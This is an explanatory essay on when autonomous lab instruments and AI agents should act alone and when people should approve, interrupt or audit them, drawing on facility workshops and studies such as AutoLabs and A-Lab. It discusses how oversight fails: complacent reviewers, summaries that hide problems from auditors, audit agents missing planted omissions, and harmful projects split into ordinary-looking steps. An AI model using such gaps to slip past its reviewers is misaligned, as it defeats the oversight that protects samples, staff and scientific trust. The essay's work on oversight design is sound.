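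Staff at large facilities are more cautious. In January 2026, 100 people from eight US Department of Energy facilities and two allied ones met at Berkeley Lab. *Agentic AI for User Facilities* (Hellert, Abramov and colleagues, 2026) reports their consensus for a "co-pilot" design, in which agents recommend actions and a person approves the consequential ones. By default, an agent could read data but not change anything. These recommendations are not binding, and they come from people who run expensive, often unique machines. The control room of Berkeley's Advanced Light Source already uses a similar design, called "plan-first" in *Agentic AI at the Advanced Light Source* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025). The agent prepares a plan before it acts, and staff can be required to approve it.

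Luthra and colleagues would let low-risk decisions proceed automatically and keep human approval for safety-critical actions and judgement calls. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), the AutoLabs system turns a chemist's request into instructions for a robot, and a person reviews them before the robot starts.

### Four features of a decision

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because each group has different decisions in mind. Four features help sort these decisions: how fast someone must decide, whether anyone can undo the result, whether a program can check it, and how serious an error would be.

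| Decision | Time available | Can anyone undo it? | Can a program check it? | Cost of an error | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Seconds | Usually | Yes, from image sharpness | A blurred image, some extra dose | Software |
| Next measurement point | Seconds to minutes | Usually, by measuring elsewhere | Partly: position and spacing, but not scientific value | One measurement | Software, within a person's limits |
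| Change of objective | Minutes to hours | Only if enough time remains | Partly: whether the instrument can measure it | Possibly the rest of the session | A person |
| Irreversible use of a unique sample | Usually hours or days | No | Partly: dose or voltage, but not whether the result is worth the sample | The sample | A person, beforehand |
| Publication of a finding | Minutes to months | Partly, with a correction | Partly: numbers against logs | Other people's time and trust | A person, except for well-tested routine results |

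A rough calculation shows how the features work together. Approval in advance is worth the trouble if

p q C > c

where p is the probability that a proposed action is wrong, q is the probability that the reviewer notices, C is the cost of the error, and c is the cost of the review, including the time the instrument stands idle. Automatic checks reduce p before a proposal reaches anyone. If people can easily undo the action, C is small.

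The X-ray scan at Argonne took about 42 seconds to measure each batch of 50 points. Suppose one batch in 20 is wasted and a reviewer catches half of those. Spending 30 seconds reviewing every batch would then save only about one second of measurement time per batch on average.

Suppose a sample took 90 days to prepare, and there is a 2% chance that the proposed measurement will ruin it without producing a useful result. A reviewer who catches half of such mistakes saves 0.9 days on average, which easily justifies an hour's discussion. Even a reviewer who catches only one in ten saves more than four hours on average, though the laboratory should not count on that review to protect the sample.

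### The test applied to five decisions

Focusing and other routine tuning are the easiest decisions to hand over to software. At Diamond Light Source, the UK's synchrotron, an optimisation program cut the time needed to adjust an X-ray mirror from a day to about ten minutes, according to the workshop report. If the sample is fragile, however, a person should set a limit on the total dose and let the software focus within that limit.

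When an instrument is choosing where to measure next, people can do more good by setting the score, the boundaries and the share of random measurements than by approving each position. They can also concentrate their effort at the start. The 2023 paper by Kalinin and colleagues describes BOARS, a system in which the operator judges early spectra by eye to show the software what to look for. After an agreed number of judgements, the software continues alone. This uses the operator's attention when the model has the least data, though the operator may not yet have seen the sample's most unusual spectra.

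Another way to limit an agent is to give it a budget, which caps the resources it can waste. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent received a task and a fixed amount of laboratory resources to allocate freely.

There is usually time to ask a person before changing an instrument's objective. At Brookhaven, the agents took a median of 12 minutes to make a change after the scientist had approved it, so a minute's thought beforehand added little delay. A program can check whether a new objective is measurable (a search of the Tennessee group's maps would have done this), but it is much harder to check whether the objective is worth pursuing. Luthra and colleagues cite a benchmark of 26 scientific tasks in which agents were good at improving a score but much weaker than people at scientific insight. In a supervised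 test of the budgeted laboratory system, the agent found the faults in a protocol, and a person decided which limitations to accept and which to try to overcome. For a night run, a scientist could approve a few alternative objectives in advance.

People should also decide whether to use up a unique sample. Luthra and colleagues note that a physical experiment often has only one instrument and one sample, so nobody can go back to an earlier state and try another route. When there is too little time for discussion, as when a spacecraft touches an asteroid, people have to authorise the action in advance and set the conditions for abandoning it.

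Whether an instrument should publish without a person's approval depends on the kind of claim. The supernova system announces one familiar class of object, its error rate has been measured, and others can add corrections in the register it uses. The A-Lab's claim to have made new materials had none of these advantages. An instrument can reasonably publish routine results marked as unconfirmed, but a person should decide whether to announce anything new.

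### When approval becomes a formality

A person who has approved a hundred sensible proposals may not read the next one carefully. The workshop report lists this complacency as a risk of automation. If it sets in, q in the formula falls towards zero, but the laboratory still pays for the review.

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about human review. The system it describes plans the steps of a chemistry experiment, calculates the amounts and checks its own work, and conventional code then writes the robot's instruction file. The five test experiments ranged from simple calibration samples to timed reactions on two plates. In the fully automatic tests, the system was given the same answer to every question it asked: "Please use your best judgment and proceed."

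According to R&D World, results improved significantly when an expert engineer worked with the system. But the expert still missed some errors, including missing stirring speeds, caps assigned to the wrong plate, and an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. When non-experts answered the system's questions, the results were less accurate than when it worked alone.

The study involved one laboratory, one type of robot and language models that are now old. It also doesn't show whether the expert trusted the system too much or found the errors hard to see. Even so, it gives good reason to choose reviewers for their knowledge of the task, since a poor answer can make a good plan worse. The formula above leaves out this harm. A simple program could have caught some of the errors the expert missed, such as a stirring step with no speed specified.

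The amount of material is another obstacle to human review. At Brookhaven, the agents changed about 27,000 lines of code over three sessions. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 75 hours to read the changes, but the sessions lasted only a little over 50 hours.

A short summary is quicker to read but may hide a problem. Summaries often hid problems from the language-model auditors in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) reports that these auditors were 53.7% accurate with the paper alone, on a balanced set where guessing would score about 50%, and 81.5% accurate with records of the work. People might do better or worse than these programs, but no reviewer can see a discarded measurement that the summary leaves out.

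Full records are not enough if the important part is hard to find. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted errors in research claims and asked audit agents to find them. In one example, a report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it, and all three agents missed the omission.

Laboratories could test their human reviewers in the same way, by planting a few harmless errors in proposed plans and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would give them an estimate of q. They could also ask for fewer approvals, each covering a whole plan, and show the reviewer what has changed since the last approved version.

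### Approving, interrupting and auditing

Of these three forms of oversight, only approval in advance can prevent an irreversible mistake. It is also the only one that delays the instrument, so it suits rare decisions with serious consequences.

Letting people interrupt an instrument has almost no downside until someone does it, but it only helps if someone notices the problem in time. On a fast electron microscope, an operator can't react quickly enough to stop an exposure that is damaging the sample, only the next one. Interruption works better when the experiment drifts slowly away from its objective, as the Brookhaven scientist saw in the plots.

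Software can also alert people to problems. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *AI/ML's Bright Future at NSLS-II* describes programs, trained on hundreds to thousands of good and bad datasets, that monitor an experiment and send messages about data quality. The laboratory adds that identifying subtle anomalies still takes an expert. At the A-Lab, Sisson reports, the robots halt if a rack jams or a sample spills, and a graduate student gets an alert and can try to fix the problem from bed. But misidentifying a powder may not trigger an alert, in which case the student wouldn't know to step in.

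An audit afterwards gives people time to examine the evidence, but it can't restore a sample or recover the session. It works well for results that can wait, and for deciding whether to give an instrument more autonomy. Suppose one report in ten has a serious error. An auditor who checks 30 reports at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one, or 79% if the auditor recognises only half the errors. The auditor must choose the reports at random, because reading only the surprising ones would miss errors in results that look normal.

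Most laboratories will need a mixture of autonomy and human oversight. A microscope could focus and choose measurement points freely, stop when a reference measurement drifts, and ask for approval before exceeding the dose budget. People could then audit a random sample of its reports each month.

### Responsibility for a wrong report

When critics challenged the A-Lab's results, the researchers had to answer them and correct the paper. Luthra and colleagues likewise say that scientists remain responsible for evaluating the evidence and should understand what would validate an agent's actions. This is a lot to ask of one scientist doing work that used to take three experts, and Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that choices such as how to model the noise may still need expert judgement.

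The workshop report by Hellert and colleagues recommends giving an agent only permissions that its user already has, for the length of the user's booking, and recording what it does. Each action then traces back to a person with the authority to take it. But that person may not have been able to spot an error. For example, a visiting scientist can't easily tell that the facility's calibration file is out of date.

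A fairer arrangement would divide responsibility by what each party can check. The facility would be responsible for calibration and its tested tools, whoever approved new code for that code, and the scientists who sign the report for its claims. They would need to agree on this before the session, because after a mistake each would have a reason to blame another.

### Keeping the skill to step in

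The same workshop report calls the loss of manual skill the most critical structural risk it identified. Operators who rarely run an instrument by hand recover more slowly when the automation fails. The mirror program at Diamond shows how skill can be lost, since staff no longer get the practice of spending a day adjusting a mirror.

Some of this skill is hard to write down. The 2023 paper by Kalinin and colleagues gives the example of a poor microscope tip. An operator can spend hours trying to improve it or give up early and make a new one, and experienced operators have a sense of when to stop. Newcomers usually learn this by working with bad tips, and automation removes that work.

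Hellert and colleagues recommend that facilities treat manual competence as an operational requirement, with training and periodic drills. Their warning rests on the participants' experience, so facilities still have to judge how often to hold the drills. Staff turnover, which reaches 20% a year at some facilities, makes competence harder to maintain because people leave with knowledge that nobody has recorded. The report also raises concerns about nights and weekends, when visiting users with little training may be running the instrument. Even if these users have the power to interrupt it, they may not know when to do so if they haven't learned what a normal measurement looks like.

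### Screening hazardous objectives

An experiment can be dangerous even if the instrument works perfectly. This matters most for laboratories that make substances, though a measurement can also help someone improve a harmful material. The liquid-handling robots described in *AEGIS* carry out any protocol they receive, regardless of its purpose. AutoLabs checks its protocols for errors in units, timing, solvents and vial arrangement, according to R&D World. A correct protocol for a dangerous compound could pass all these checks.

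Facilities already have rules for hazardous work done by people. The Advanced Photon Source, Argonne's synchrotron, requires its partner groups to run a safety review programme for their experiments and to get written approval from a division director before changing their operations. The facility can halt any activity it considers unsafe, and it designs and maintains the interlocks that protect people at the beamline.

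The same principles could apply to agents, but reviewing the original experiment isn't enough if the agent can change the objective halfway through. Reviewers could approve a range of materials, conditions and purposes. Software outside the agent could then block any request outside the approved materials and conditions until a person has reviewed it. Purpose is harder for software to check, because someone can divide a harmful project into steps that each look ordinary. A person therefore needs to review the whole series of requests. A safety officer who knows the equipment may need help from a specialist who would recognise what the steps could accomplish together.
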